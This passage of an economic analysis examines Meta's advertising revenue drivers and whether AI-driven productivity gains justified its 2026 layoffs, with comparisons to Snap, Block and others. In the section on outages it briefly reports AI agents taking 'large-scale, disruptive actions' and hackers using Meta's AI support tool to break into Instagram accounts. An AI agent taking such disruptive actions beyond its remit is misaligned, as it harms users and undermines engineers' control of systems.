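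People who use Instagram pay for it with their attention. Advertisers pay Meta for ad impressions, each of which is one showing of one ad to one person, or for results such as clicks and sales. The revenue of such a business is

ad revenue = users × hours per user × ads per hour × price per ad

An advertising business can grow quickly even if its number of users, hours per user, ads per hour and price per ad each grow slowly, because its revenue is the product of all four. An app with 1,000 daily users who each spend an hour a day on it and see 20 ads an hour, at one cent an ad, takes in $200 a day. If all four factors rise by 10 percent, revenue rises by 46 percent.

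Cheaper engineering doesn't directly change any of the four. When the furniture maker's costs fell, it could cut the price of a table and sell more tables. Meta can't cut the price of Instagram because users already pay nothing. Advertisers buy at auction, and they bid based on what an ad earns them, not on what Meta pays its engineers. Charging them less wouldn't give Meta more ads to sell, because the number of ads depends on how long people look at the apps and how many ads they put up with. If engineers' pay halved, Meta could show the same ads at the same prices and keep the savings as profit.

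In the headcount equation, pass-through is close to zero, so for volume work the equation reduces to m − a, where m is the growth in sales that would have happened anyway and a is the growth in productivity.

More productive engineers can still raise revenue by making better products, such as an app that holds people's attention for longer or a system that picks ads people are more likely to act on. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li gave much the same two drivers of revenue: engaging people and making money from that engagement.

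### What an advertiser will bid

Suppose a shoe shop makes $40 on each sale before paying for ads, and one ad in 1,000 leads to a sale. An ad is worth 4 cents to the shop on average, so the shop can bid up to 4 cents without losing money. If Meta's system gets better at finding people who want shoes, so that two ads in 1,000 lead to a sale, the shop can bid up to 8 cents.

Whether Meta receives the extra 4 cents depends on the other bidders. In a simple auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. (Meta's auction is more complicated, and the result also depends on how likely the person is to respond.) If a hat shop bids 3 cents, the shoe shop wins and pays 3 cents. If only the shoe shop's sales rate doubles, the price stays at 3 cents and the shoe shop keeps the whole gain. If both shops' sales rates double, the hat shop can bid 6 cents, so the price doubles to 6 cents.

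Better predictions can even lower the price of an ad. If the system learns that one person buys only shoes and another only hats, the shoe shop and the hat shop stop bidding for each other's customers, and neither has a rival to outbid. This is probably rare at Meta, where another shoe shop is nearly always bidding too. AdExchanger described a Meta system that picks several thousand relevant ads from a pool of tens of millions before the final choice.

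Budgets are a more serious limit. With $4,000 a month to spend at 4 cents an ad, the shoe shop buys 100,000 ads and makes 100 sales. If ads become twice as effective and twice as expensive, it buys 50,000 ads and still makes 100 sales. Meta earns more from this shop only if the shop raises its budget.

Some advertisers can also serve only a limited number of customers. A photographer who can work at only 40 weddings a year has no use for a 41st booking. If filling the calendar used to take 20,000 ads and now takes 10,000, the photographer will buy fewer ads and may well spend less on them. This is the same argument aurareturn makes, with ads in place of employees.

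Meta says its ads are becoming more effective. On the second-quarter call, Li credited a group of improved models with 8.3 percent more ad clicks on Facebook and 15.7 percent more conversions, meaning purchases or other actions the advertiser wants. A year earlier, AdExchanger reported that better ad selection had raised conversions by roughly 5 percent on Instagram and 3 percent on Facebook. These results show no sign that improvements are running out, but Meta chose which ones to announce, and they come from different systems. Meta was also using far more computing power by 2026, so we can't infer from the gains how much another engineer would add.

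Conversions can also overstate what an ad is worth, because some of the buyers would have bought anyway. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis found in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (2015) that when eBay experimentally stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name, nearly all the lost clicks came back through the free search results. An ad system that gets better at finding people who would have bought anyway will report more conversions without adding many sales.

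How advertisers spend their budgets is therefore better evidence. EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026) reported Meta's statement that businesses following its AI assistant's recommendations got nearly 5 percent more conversions at the same cost per conversion, and spent 9 percent more than similar businesses that didn't use them. At the same cost per conversion, 5 percent more conversions should mean 5 percent more spending, so the two figures presumably cover different groups or periods. Businesses already planning to expand may also have been more willing to follow the recommendations.

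### Meta's impressions, prices and users

The table starts with the quarter in which Meta (2025) reported showing 14 percent more ads at a 10 percent higher average price. Every figure is growth over the same quarter of the previous year.

| Quarter | Ad impressions | Price per ad | Ad revenue | Daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | +14% | +10% | +26% | +8% |
| Q4 2025 | +18% | +6% | +24% | +7% |
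| Q1 2026 | +19% | +12% | +33% | +4% |
| Q2 2026 | +14% | +12% | +27% | +3% |
| Q3 2026 | +10% | +14% | +26% | +3% |

In the latest quarter, Meta showed 10 percent more ads at a 14 percent higher price, which should have raised its ad revenue by 1.10 × 1.14 − 1, or about 25 percent. Meta reported 26 percent, and the difference arises because it rounds the figures for ad volume and price.

Only a small part of this growth comes from new users. Meta had 3.64 billion daily users in September 2026, up 3 percent, so the number of ads per user rose by about 7 percent. People spent longer on the apps, saw more ads per hour, or both. On the second-quarter call, Li said that time spent had grown by double digits on Instagram and by 9 percent on Facebook video. Li also mentioned "ad load optimizations", which are changes to how many ads people see and where.

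Exchange rates distort the price column. When the dollar falls, an ad that sells for the same number of euros brings in more dollars. Meta (2026) reported that ad revenue grew 33 percent in the first quarter, but only 29 percent at the previous year's exchange rates. At those rates, the average price rose by about 8 percent rather than 12. The effect was much smaller in the second quarter, when the same adjustment reduced growth from 27 percent to 26 (Meta, 2026).

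The average price also depends on where Meta shows its ads. If it sells 1,000 ads in a rich country at 10 cents each and 1,000 in a poor country at 1 cent each, the average is 5.5 cents. If it then sells twice as many in the poor country, the average falls to 4 cents, although no advertiser pays less. In the second quarter of 2026, impressions rose by 17 percent and prices by 1 percent in Asia-Pacific, while impressions rose by 9 percent and prices by 20 percent in the US and Canada, according to PPC Land. Advertising revenue therefore grew by roughly 18 percent in Asia-Pacific and 31 percent in the US and Canada, where most people who want a Facebook account have had one for years. The pattern was similar in the third quarter of 2025, when PPC Land reported that impressions rose by 23 percent and prices by 1 percent in Asia-Pacific, while impressions rose by 8 percent and prices by 13 percent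 in the US and Canada.

When an advertiser pays 14 percent more for the same ad, Meta has no more posts to review or complaints to answer. To estimate how many people it needs for that work, Meta should compare their productivity growth with the growth in posts, ads and complaints. If complaints had grown by only 3 percent, in line with users, using revenue growth of 26 percent would give far too high an estimate.

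### Why these figures don't reveal an elasticity

An elasticity describes how buyers respond when the price changes and everything else stays the same. In the last row, advertisers bought more ads at higher prices. If Meta had only offered more ads to the same advertisers, with the same customers and budgets, the price would have had to fall for all the ads to sell. It rose, so advertisers must have become willing to pay more for a given number of ads, which economists call a shift in demand. The last row therefore doesn't show that advertisers hardly care about the price.

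The size of the shift depends on the price elasticity of demand for ads, which we don't know and can't work out from these figures alone. If the elasticity is 2, 10 percent more ads would by themselves have lowered the price by about 5 percent, so the amount advertisers would pay for a given number of ads must have risen by 20 percent to produce the increase Meta reported. If the elasticity is 0.5, the extra ads would have lowered the price by 17 percent, and willingness to pay must have risen by 38 percent.

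Several things could have shifted demand. For the second quarter, Li listed factors including better ad performance, a stronger economy than a year earlier and the exchange rate. EconoTimes notes that Meta did not specify how much of its third-quarter growth came from AI.

There are hints that more ads hold the price down. Meta (2026) reported that in the fourth quarter of 2025 impressions rose by 18 percent and prices by only 6 percent. Over five quarters, prices rose fastest in the quarter when impressions rose slowest, but that is too few quarters to separate the effect of more ads from everything else that was changing. To measure the elasticity, Meta could increase the number of ads in some randomly chosen countries and see how prices there change. Choosing users at random wouldn't work as well, because the same advertisers would be bidding for the users who saw more ads and the users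 who didn't.

### How far each factor can go

**Users.** The International Telecommunication Union estimated that six billion people were online in 2025. More than a billion of them were in China, which blocks Meta's main apps. That leaves perhaps 4.9 billion, including children too young to sign up, so Meta could add at most about 35 percent to its 3.64 billion users. At 3 percent growth a year, it would reach that limit in ten years. Most of the new users would live where ads are cheap. Governments can also cut off existing users, and Meta lost some in early 2026 when Russia restricted WhatsApp and Iran's internet was disrupted.

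**Hours.** If someone spends an hour a day on Instagram and that time grows by 10 percent a year, they will spend 97 minutes a day after five years and more than two and a half hours after ten. Growth at that rate can't go on for long. On the call, Zuckerberg promised a "nearly infinite universe of personalized content" from Meta's new image and video models, but people won't have more free time to spend on it. Meta also has to compete for those hours with services such as YouTube, which had a record 15.8 percent of US television viewing in August (Rijo, 2026, *YouTube ad revenue gains 9% to $11.2bn, its slowest growth of 2026*).

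**Ads per hour.** More ads eventually drive people away. Suppose people would use an app for 60 minutes a day without ads, and one minute less for each ad shown per hour. At 20 ads an hour, they would stay for 40 minutes and see 13.3 ads. At 30, they would stay for 30 minutes and see 15. At 40, they would stay for 20 minutes and see 13.3 again. The most profitable number in this example is below 30, because each extra ad also lowers the auction price. Meta has more room to add ads in apps that previously had few. It finished bringing ads to Threads worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 and was still introducing them in WhatsApp's Status feature. But Li said growth on lower-earning services and in lower-earning regions was holding down the average price.

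The **price per ad** can't exceed the advertiser's profit on a sale multiplied by the chance that the ad causes one. That chance isn't fixed at one in 1,000, so the price per ad has more room to grow than the other factors.

Suppose that Meta's users grow by 3 percent a year for five years, and that over the whole period time per user grows by 20 percent and ads per hour by 10 percent. Meta would then show 53 percent more ads. To triple its ad revenue, it would also have to nearly double the price per ad, by raising it about 14 percent a year. It achieved that rate in the latest quarter. Sustaining it for five years would require advertisers to spend far more, and whether they will depends on the size of the whole advertising market.

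### The size of the advertising market

WPP Media, which buys advertising for large companies, estimated in its December 2025 forecast, *This Year Next Year*, that worldwide advertising revenue would reach $1.14 trillion that year and grow 7.1 percent in 2026. World GDP was about $117 trillion, so advertising was roughly 1 percent of it. Meta's 2025 ad revenue was $196.2 billion, or 17 percent of WPP Media's worldwide estimate.

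Meta has been growing much faster than that. In the first nine months of 2026 its ad revenue was $177.4 billion, compared with $138.0 billion a year earlier, an increase of 29 percent. Had it merely kept pace with the forecast for the market, it would have gained $9.8 billion. It gained $39.4 billion, so about three quarters of the increase came from a larger share of the market. (Part of that was the weaker dollar.)

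The forecast may have been too low. If the whole market grows by 7.1 percent and Meta by 29 percent, everybody else's ad revenue would grow by less than 3 percent. Yet ad revenue at Alphabet, which is larger than Meta, rose by 10.5 percent to about $82 billion in the third quarter (Rijo 2026, *Google's ad growth slows to 10.5%*). Even if the market is growing by 12 percent, more than half of Meta's increase comes from gaining share.

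This kind of calculation doesn't show who lost the money. Alphabet's ad revenue rose by nearly $8 billion in the quarter and Meta's by $13 billion, so Meta gained on its largest rival without obviously taking revenue from it. Both could be taking budgets that would once have gone to newspapers and television. As less of that spending is left to take, Meta will have to win customers from stronger competitors or wait for the market to expand.

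The United States has the longest records of advertising spending. Robert Coen, a forecaster at the advertising agency McCann-Erickson, estimated that advertising made up between about 1.6 and 2.5 percent of US GDP from the late 1940s to the early 2000s. Television, cable and the web all arrived during that time, but none of them permanently raised advertising above that range.

Maxwell McCombs called this kind of stability the principle of relative constancy in *Mass Media in the Marketplace* (1972). According to the principle, consumers and advertisers together spend a roughly fixed share of the economy on mass media, so a new medium has to take most of its money from older ones. If this holds for online advertising, Meta can grow only as fast as the economy once it has taken all the share it can.

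The principle has had plenty of critics. Wood and O'Hare, in *Paying for the Video Revolution* (1991), found that US consumers' spending on media rose faster than their incomes during the 1980s, when people were buying video recorders and subscribing to cable, though advertisers might behave differently from consumers. Others have objected that the principle describes a pattern without explaining it. The pattern is also fairly loose. Moving from the bottom of Coen's range to the top would raise advertising revenue by more than half with no growth in GDP, which is a large difference for a firm deciding how many people to employ.

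### Whether AI could raise advertising's share of GDP

Zuckerberg expects the old pattern to change. On Meta's earnings call in April 2025, he told investors that if the company's plans worked out, productivity gains from AI would make advertising a noticeably larger part of the world economy over the coming years. Under those plans, a business would tell Meta its goal and how much it would pay for each result, and AI would make the ads, choose the audience and measure the sales. He has an obvious interest in investors believing this.

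A natural way to defend the prediction is to say that better ads are worth more, so companies will spend more on them. That isn't enough. Dorfman and Steiner worked out in *Optimal Advertising and Optimal Quality* (1954) how much a company should spend. Their rule can be written as

advertising ÷ sales = profit margin × advertising elasticity

The profit margin is what the company keeps from an extra dollar of sales, before paying for ads. The advertising elasticity is the percentage rise in sales when the company buys one percent more advertising.

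A company with sales of $10 million, a margin of 40 percent and an advertising elasticity of 0.05 should spend 2 percent of its sales, or $200,000, on ads. Another $2,000 of ads would bring in $5,000 of sales and $2,000 of profit before the cost of the ads, which would only just cover that cost.

If every ad became twice as effective, the same budget would bring in about 3.5 percent more sales. But if one percent more advertising still raises sales by 0.05 percent, the best budget is still 2 percent of sales, so it grows only as much as sales do, by about 4 percent. Similarly, the number of engineers at the logarithmic company didn't change when their productivity tripled. The stable ratio of advertising to sales may partly explain why decades of improvement in advertising did so little to its share of GDP. If only Meta's ads improve, companies have good reason to move money to Meta from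 other places, but Meta's growth would then come from gaining market share.

For advertising's share of GDP to rise, something else has to change as well.

- The next ad could become more valuable compared with the ones before it. A company that had already reached everyone it knew how to reach might discover new groups of customers, which would raise the advertising elasticity.
- Businesses that never advertised could start. If a campaign costs $2,000 to prepare and would earn a small café $1,500, the café won't run it. If AI brings the preparation down to $50, it will. On the second-quarter call, Zuckerberg said that nine million small businesses were using at least one of Meta's AI tools for making ads, but did not say how many of them were new to advertising.
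- Companies could pay for ads with money they now spend on selling in other ways. A shop on a busy street pays rent partly for the people who walk past, while an online shop pays Meta to bring people in. Online commerce led the growth in Meta's ad sales in the third quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Meta books reserve for $25bn New Mexico penalty, quarterly filing shows*, which fits this account.

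The last route could also make Zuckerberg's prediction come true through the way statisticians classify spending. Meta now sells AI agents that answer a business's customers and complete sales, and Zuckerberg expects more of these products to be priced like ads, with businesses paying only when they get results. If statisticians count those payments as advertising, advertising's share of GDP will rise even though the businesses are paying Meta for work that their own sales staff used to do.

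Growth in Meta's AI ad tools is poor evidence for any of these routes. Sales through its most automated tools were running at over $60 billion a year in the third quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land, and at over $75 billion by the second quarter of 2026. Much of that could come from advertisers who used to set up the same campaigns by hand.

### What tripling would require

If Meta's ad revenue kept growing by 26 percent a year, it would triple in a little under five years, to almost $590 billion. Suppose world GDP grows by 5 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. If advertising stays at 1 percent of GDP, Meta would need 40 percent of the world's advertising, up from 17 percent. If Meta's share stays at 17 percent, advertising would have to reach 2.3 percent of world GDP, which is near the top of Coen's range for the United States. A combination of the two is easier to believe,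 though still ambitious. If advertising rose to 1.3 percent of GDP, Meta would need 30 percent of the market.

Revenue from sources other than ads won't do much to change this for some time. Meta made about $1.5 billion from those sources in the third quarter of 2026, including sales of glasses, subscriptions and paid messages on WhatsApp. If that tripled, total revenue would rise by less than 5 percent. EconoTimes reported that more than ten million people had set up Meta's Muse personal agents within six weeks, and that the company saw commerce fees and subscriptions as possible ways to earn money from them. The report gave no revenue figure.

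Aurareturn's claim that Meta's market can't triple is therefore a safe assumption for the next year or two, but much less safe for the next five. Meta's ad revenue has been growing slightly faster than 24.6 percent a year, the rate at which output per person would triple over five years.

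## Checking the argument against Meta's 2026 job cuts

Meta's revenue was growing at about this rate when the company laid off a tenth of its staff in May 2026. Aurareturn wrote the comment a month earlier, knowing little more than that the cuts were coming. Reporters have since obtained some of Meta's internal plans and productivity figures, which can be used to test the argument.

### From the 2022 layoffs to the cancelled second round

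Meta announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022. It announced plans to cut 10,000 more jobs in 2023, which Zuckerberg called the "year of efficiency" (Fortune, 2025). Headcount fell from a peak of about 87,000 to about 67,000 by the end of 2023, and then Meta started hiring again. Orosz writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that by 2025 headcount was back at its 2022 level. That is true of early 2022 but not of the peak, since Meta ended 2025 with 78,865 people.

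According to Reuters' *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), Meta's next plan was for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, with small "talent-dense" groups overseeing it. Zuckerberg and his senior managers drew up the plan at a retreat in Hawaii in January 2026 and called it Project OT, for Organisation Transformation. Executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60 percent, with one round of cuts and transfers in May and another in November. One human-resources executive expected the layoffs to be at least as large as the cuts of around 25 percent three years earlier.

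Meta confirmed that the project existed, according to Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, an account of the Reuters investigation. The company said that the 60 percent scenarios covered only some teams and had always included the option of moving people to other work, and that it never intended to cut 60 percent of its whole staff.

Part of the plan grew out of a 2025 pilot. TechSpot describes five small teams, or pods, that used AI to build prototypes in four-week sprints. Each pod had two or three engineers and a designer. An internal guide later proposed replacing teams of 10 to 20 specialists with pods of three to five people.

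In its April memo, Meta told staff that it would lay off 10 percent of them and leave about 6,000 open roles unfilled, partly to offset its other investments. On the night of 19 May, Zuckerberg called off planning for the November round of layoffs. Meta still cut about 8,000 jobs the next day and moved 7,000 people into AI roles that week, according to The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026). Some of the reassigned engineers had to write programming puzzles to train AI models.

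Zuckerberg then told the remaining staff that he did not expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026. IBTimes UK's *After Axing 8,000 Jobs, Mark Zuckerberg Admits Meta 'Made Mistakes'* reported that he admitted in a later memo that Meta had made mistakes. The company let some reassigned engineers return to their old teams. At a staff meeting in July, he said that progress in AI agents "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", but that he still expected benefits within three to six months.

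### Revenue, costs and headcount

Meta's revenue rose quickly throughout this period, and its costs rose faster. The percentages in the table measure growth from the same quarter a year earlier.

| Quarter | Revenue | Costs | Capital spending | Headcount at end of quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q4 2025 | $59.9bn (+24%) | $35.1bn (+40%) | $22.1bn | 78,865 |
| Q1 2026 | $56.3bn (+33%) | $33.4bn (+35%) | $19.8bn | 77,986 |
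| Q2 2026 | $60.8bn (+28%) | $42.0bn (+55%) | $31.1bn | 75,472 |
| Q3 2026 | $64.6bn (+26%) | $51.6bn (+68%) | — | — |

Capital spending buys things that last for years, such as data centres and chips, so it enters the costs column only gradually. Meta explained in its second-quarter results that the June headcount still includes about 8,000 people it had laid off. Without them, it had about 67,500 employees, almost the same number as at the end of 2023.

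Legal charges inflate the costs in the last two rows. They came to $2.4 billion in the second quarter, and in the third quarter Meta booked a reserve for a penalty in New Mexico. Without the legal charges and severance pay, second-quarter costs would still have risen by 42 percent.

### The cut that a tripling would imply

Meta's revenue grew by 28 percent in the second quarter. If its staff had become three times as productive over the same period, and revenue measures output, Meta would have needed 1.28 ÷ 3, or 43 percent, of its staff. It could have cut the other 57 percent, or about 44,700 of the 77,986 people it employed in March.

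The same arithmetic gives the rise in output per person that would justify other cuts.

| Size of cut | Rise in output per person needed |
|---|---|
| 10% (the May layoffs) | 42% |
| 19% (the layoffs and the moves to AI work) | 58% |
| 25% (the low end of the executive's projection) | 71% |
| 57% (aurareturn's tripling) | 200% |
| 60% (the most drastic scenario for a team) | 220% |

In a June post that The Next Web cites, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that changes to the code of the company's internal platforms and infrastructure had risen by 220 percent in a year. That happens to match the figure in the 60 percent scenario, which would fit exactly if code counted as output. But the number of changes that reached users as new or upgraded features had risen by only 36 percent.

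Headcount had barely changed over that year, so features per employee also rose by roughly 36 percent. If Meta needed its output to grow by 28 percent, it could have managed with 6 percent fewer people, or about 4,600. Meta actually cut 10 percent, which is much closer to 6 percent than to 57 percent.

However, rising ad prices account for part of the revenue growth. If the amount of work had grown by only 3 percent, in line with the number of users, a 36 percent productivity gain would justify a cut of 24 percent. Work such as customer support may well have grown that slowly, but the number of new features is weak evidence of how productive support staff have become. The amount of work for the engineers who build features depends on how many more features Meta decides are worth having.

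*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Nagappan, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer rose by 51 percent in a year and that the average change more than doubled in length. Multiplying the two gives about three times as much code per developer. AI agents accounted for over 80 percent of the growth.

Meanwhile, a smaller share of changes got a timely review, which may be one reason so little of the extra code became features. (The formula for turning a faster task into a firm-wide gain also gives 36 percent if coding took up a little under 40 percent of the work and became 3.2 times as fast.)

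Meta has been trying to remove that bottleneck. Nagappan describes a system that automatically reviews low-risk code changes and has put more than 331,000 of them into use. It reduced the median review time by 35 percent. The changes it put into use led to production incidents at one fiftieth the rate of other changes, though it selects changes that look safe, which should cause fewer problems anyway. If more of the checking becomes automatic, the output of features may start to catch up with the output of code.

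### Whether productivity or demand fell short

The premise about productivity failed first. Producing 36 percent more features with the same number of people is a large gain for one year, but it is far less than a 60 percent cut requires. The premise about demand was barely tested. Revenue growth of 28 percent would not have absorbed a sudden tripling of output, so aurareturn was right about that, but the actual productivity gain was only slightly larger than the growth in revenue.

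Reuters could not determine why Zuckerberg cancelled the November round, and Bosworth's post with the 36 percent figure came a month later. One possible reason is that the productivity gain was too small. According to Politis, internal data were already beginning to suggest this by May. But staff were also in open revolt, partly because Meta had started recording their keystrokes and mouse movements to train AI agents, and some investors were questioning the spending on AI.

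Meta's planners may not have thought much about demand. The published accounts of Project OT mention no limit on how far the advertising business could grow. Orosz describes the project's underlying assumption as being that smaller teams with AI would work as well as the old ones did. Any firm that assumes this and is content with its present output will cut staff, whatever the size of its market.

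Meta moved almost as many people to other work as it dismissed, so it evidently thought that work was worth paying for and did not simply prefer savings to extra output. That fits Huang's case for keeping people and doing more, although many of the engineers thought the new work was rote. According to TechSpot, Meta said the engineers' data helped train a model it released in July.

The productivity gain may also have grown since. Zuckerberg's forecast of benefits within three to six months runs to January 2027. In the third-quarter results, he told investors that Meta was "seeing velocity across the board", but Meta gave no figure to compare with the 36 percent. He still thinks companies could get smaller. In an essay quoted by The Next Web, he predicts an abundance of jobs overall but writes that "company sizes may shrink".

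### Paying for AI

Meta's stated reason for the layoffs doesn't require anyone to have become more productive. In January, Meta expected capital spending of $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026, up from $72.2 billion in 2025. Within a week of the April memo, it raised that range to $125 billion to $145 billion, mainly because it expected to pay more for components.

The layoffs could cover only a small part of the increase in Meta's capital spending, which is set to rise by at least $58 billion. If each of the 8,000 people cost Meta $500,000 a year, the layoffs would save $4 billion a year. The $500,000 figure is plausible, since share awards alone cost the company an average of about $177,000 per employee in the first half of 2026. At that figure, even dismissing every employee would save less than $58 billion a year.

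However, saving $4 billion a year matters more when a company has little cash to spare. Meta's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from $8.5 billion in the second quarter of 2025 to $784 million in the second quarter of 2026, when Meta also raised almost $25 billion in long-term debt. An extra $1 billion would have more than doubled free cash flow that quarter, though the actual cash saving would be smaller because Meta pays its staff partly in shares.

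Cuts driven by productivity should fall mostly on the teams whose work AI has sped up, while cuts driven by a need for money should follow Meta's budget even when output per person is flat. Orosz estimates that about 10 percent of engineers lost their jobs, the same share as in the whole company. That looks more like a budget target than a response to better coding tools, but the average could hide large differences between teams.

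Meta is also spending more on the people it keeps. Share-based pay in the second quarter was 58 percent higher than a year earlier, although headcount had fallen slightly. According to TechSpot, Meta intended to use some of the savings from job cuts for large pay offers to top AI engineers. So the investments that the layoffs helped to offset probably included staff pay as well as chips.

### Overhiring, smaller rivals and investors

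A company that has hired too many people should cut the teams that grew the most, whether or not they use AI, and stop recruiting. Overhiring explains the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 better than those of 2026. In 2025 Meta's headcount rose by 6 percent and its revenue by 22 percent. In January 2026, Meta told investors that employee pay, including pay for new hires in AI and other priority areas, would be the second-largest source of cost growth that year. It still had about 6,000 open roles when it announced the layoffs. Meta could have had too many people in some jobs and too few in others, but it didn't act as if it thought it had too many overall.

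Orosz suggests that Zuckerberg was afraid of being overtaken by a small company that uses AI well, as Facebook once overtook Myspace, which had twice as many employees. Such a fear would lead Meta to reorganise into small teams in a hurry, even with record revenue and before anyone had shown that the tools were good enough. Meta did something close to this, as its executives visited startups in Asia and commissioned research on how AI companies organise themselves, and by June at least 11 units were using pods.

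Orosz calls the explanation a "hunch", and the visits could equally have been an ordinary search for ways to work better. A company can also adopt pods without employing fewer people, for example by splitting a team of 16 into four pods that work on different products. Orosz also points out that AI startups have small teams because they grew slowly, and never had to dismiss most of a large team.

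The last explanation is that Meta wanted to please investors, but its secrecy about Project OT counts against this. Meta had good reason to think layoffs would please them, because its shares nearly tripled in 2023, the year of efficiency. But a company that cuts jobs to impress investors should want them to know about it. When Reuters reported in March that Meta was planning to lay off 20 percent or more of its staff, the company dismissed the report as "speculative".

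S&P Global (2026) reported that Meta's shares fell after its second-quarter results. Analysts raised their forecasts of the company's 2026 revenue by 0.3 percent and its expenses by 2.5 percent, and lowered their profit forecasts. The fall was mostly a reaction to spending on AI, so it is weak evidence of what investors thought of the layoffs, and even weaker evidence of what Zuckerberg had hoped they would think.

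Several of these explanations can be true at once. A company that needs money has more reason to believe an optimistic forecast of what AI can do. On the available evidence, the expected productivity gain probably explains why the plan was so large, and the need for money helps explain why Meta went ahead with part of it in May after dropping the rest.

### Costs outside the headcount arithmetic

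Severance is the best-documented cost. Meta recorded $1.18 billion for the May layoffs, or roughly $148,000 per person. If the company saves $500,000 a year per person, it recovers that in less than four months.

A hiring freeze would have avoided the severance but taken longer. At the information sector's recent quit rate of 1.1 percent a month, about 8,000 people would have left within ten months, and Meta would have spent about $1.6 billion in the meantime on those who had not yet left. The layoffs were therefore cheaper only if most of those people would have had little useful work to do. That was far from certain, because features had increased by 36 percent rather than 200 percent.

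Outages are harder to attribute. Internal posts obtained by Reuters show that major technical and security incidents rose by 40 percent over the previous year, and the time staff spent dealing with them rose by 70 percent. Meta declined to comment. Infrastructure teams were already warning about reliability in March, and an April post described AI agents taking "large-scale, disruptive actions", so the layoffs can't have caused all of the trouble. The 36 percent figure already includes the effect of engineers producing fewer features because they spent time on repairs, but it doesn't count the harm to users.

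In June, hackers used Meta's AI customer support tool to get into well-known Instagram accounts, including the dormant account of the Obama White House. One such mistake can do more harm than many slow replies, so cutting a support team may not save money even if the team can answer questions three times as fast.

Small teams also struggle to cover on-call work, because someone has to be available to deal with failures every week of the year, however quickly the team writes code. Each person is on call for about three and a half weeks a year in a team of 15, but for 13 weeks in a pod of four, and longer when somebody is ill. Orosz thinks a healthy rota needs at least six engineers. Dividing output by output per worker doesn't account for this minimum.

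The evidence on lost knowledge is mostly anecdotal. Orosz spoke to teams whose key engineers Meta had moved to AI training work, and reports that some teams that lost 30 to 40 percent of their people struggled with their workload. This is plausible even if the people who left had no special knowledge. A team that loses 30 percent of its staff and gains 36 percent in output per person produces about 5 percent less than before, and one that loses 40 percent produces about 18 percent less.

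Orosz also describes a wave of resignations after the May cuts. In June, Orosz had already accused Meta's leaders of wrecking a successful engineering culture (*Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?*, 2026). Orosz is a critic with good contacts, but gives no count of how many people left. The fall in morale is better documented. In Meta's internal survey, the share of staff with a favourable view dropped from 74 to 55 percent, but unhappy staff may stay if other companies aren't hiring.

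If the layoffs led another 2,000 engineers to resign, and replacing each one cost $250,000, Meta would lose $500 million, an eighth of what the cuts save in a year. Meta could afford that, but the engineers who can most easily find another job are often the ones a smaller team most needs.

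## Checking it against other firms and occupations

Meta's revenue was growing quickly when it cut staff, so its layoffs are weak evidence about firms with less room to grow. Researchers could test the argument on those firms by comparing ones that became more productive by the same amount. If the argument is right, the firms in slower-growing markets should have cut more of their staff.

Suppose two firms each raise output per worker by 20 percent. If one firm's market grows by 5 percent, it needs 12.5 percent fewer people, while the other needs about 8 percent more if its market grows by 30 percent. Firms in shrinking markets lay people off even without new tools, so those layoffs are not evidence for the argument. A better test is whether firms switch from hiring to cutting when their productivity starts to grow faster than their market.

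### What a test would need

A researcher would have to measure each firm's productivity gain without using its sales, because revenue per employee rises after almost any layoff, whatever the cause.

The researcher would also need a forecast of each market made before the tools arrived. Actual sales can't replace that forecast, because a firm that dismisses half its sales team may grow more slowly as a result. Headcount should include contractors, cover at least two years to capture hiring freezes and later rehiring, and separate volume work from development work.

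Most importantly, the data must include firms that didn't cut anyone. Suppose 20 of 100 slow-growing firms lay people off after adopting AI, and so do 20 of 400 fast-growing ones. A list of layoff announcements would contain 20 firms from each group, even though the slow-growing firms were four times as likely to cut.

Announcements also contain only the company's own account of its reasons. Fortune (2026) reported that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks many large companies are overstaffed by 75 percent and now have a "silver bullet excuse" in AI. The 75 percent is a guess, but a chief executive who hired too many people has an obvious reason to blame AI.

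### Five companies that cut staff

The table compares five technology companies that announced layoffs in the first five months of 2026. The growth figures are for revenue in the latest quarter around the announcement, except that Block's is for gross profit and Atlassian's is for its cloud business. The fourth column shows how much output per person would have to rise for the remaining staff to keep up with that growth.

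| Company | Growth | Staff cut | Productivity gain needed | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snap | 12% | 16% | 33% | Profitability, helped by AI |
| Pinterest | 17% | Under 15% | Up to 38% | Moving resources to AI |
| Block | 24% | Over 40% | Over 100% | Smaller teams can do more with AI |
| Atlassian | Over 25% | 10% | About 39% | Paying for AI and sales |
| Cloudflare | 34% | 20% | 68% | Reorganising around AI agents |

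The two slowest-growing companies cut about 15 percent of their staff, and the other three cut 23 percent on average. The argument predicts the opposite. But this is weak evidence against it, because the correlation between growth and the size of the cut falls to roughly zero if we add Meta, which cut 10 percent while its revenue grew 33 percent.

Comparing companies in the same business is a little more informative. Meta, Pinterest and Snap all make their money from advertising and can buy the same AI tools, and the fastest-growing of them made the smallest cut. If Meta and Snap had become equally productive, Meta should have kept a 19 percent larger share of its staff than Snap did. It kept a 7 percent larger share. The difference is in the expected direction but too small, and both companies had other reasons to cut.

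At Snap, one of those reasons was pressure from an investor. The Next Web's *Snap cuts 1,000 jobs as Spiegel bets AI can do the work* (2026) reported that Irenic Capital Management had publicly urged the company to eliminate about 1,000 roles. Snap then cut about 1,000, so the number probably did not come from measuring productivity. Snap's chief executive, Spiegel (2026), told staff in *Organizational Changes at Snap* that the company would also close more than 300 open roles and lower its yearly costs by more than $500 million. Associated Press' *Snap to cut about 1,000 jobs, or 16% of its global workforce* (2026) put the expected cost of the cuts at $95 million to $130 million. Spiegel mentioned AI, but mainly as a way for teams to work faster after the cuts. Levine (2026) also noted in *Snap to Cut 16% of Its Workforce in Quest for Profitability* that user growth had slowed, so a weaker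 market may have played some part.

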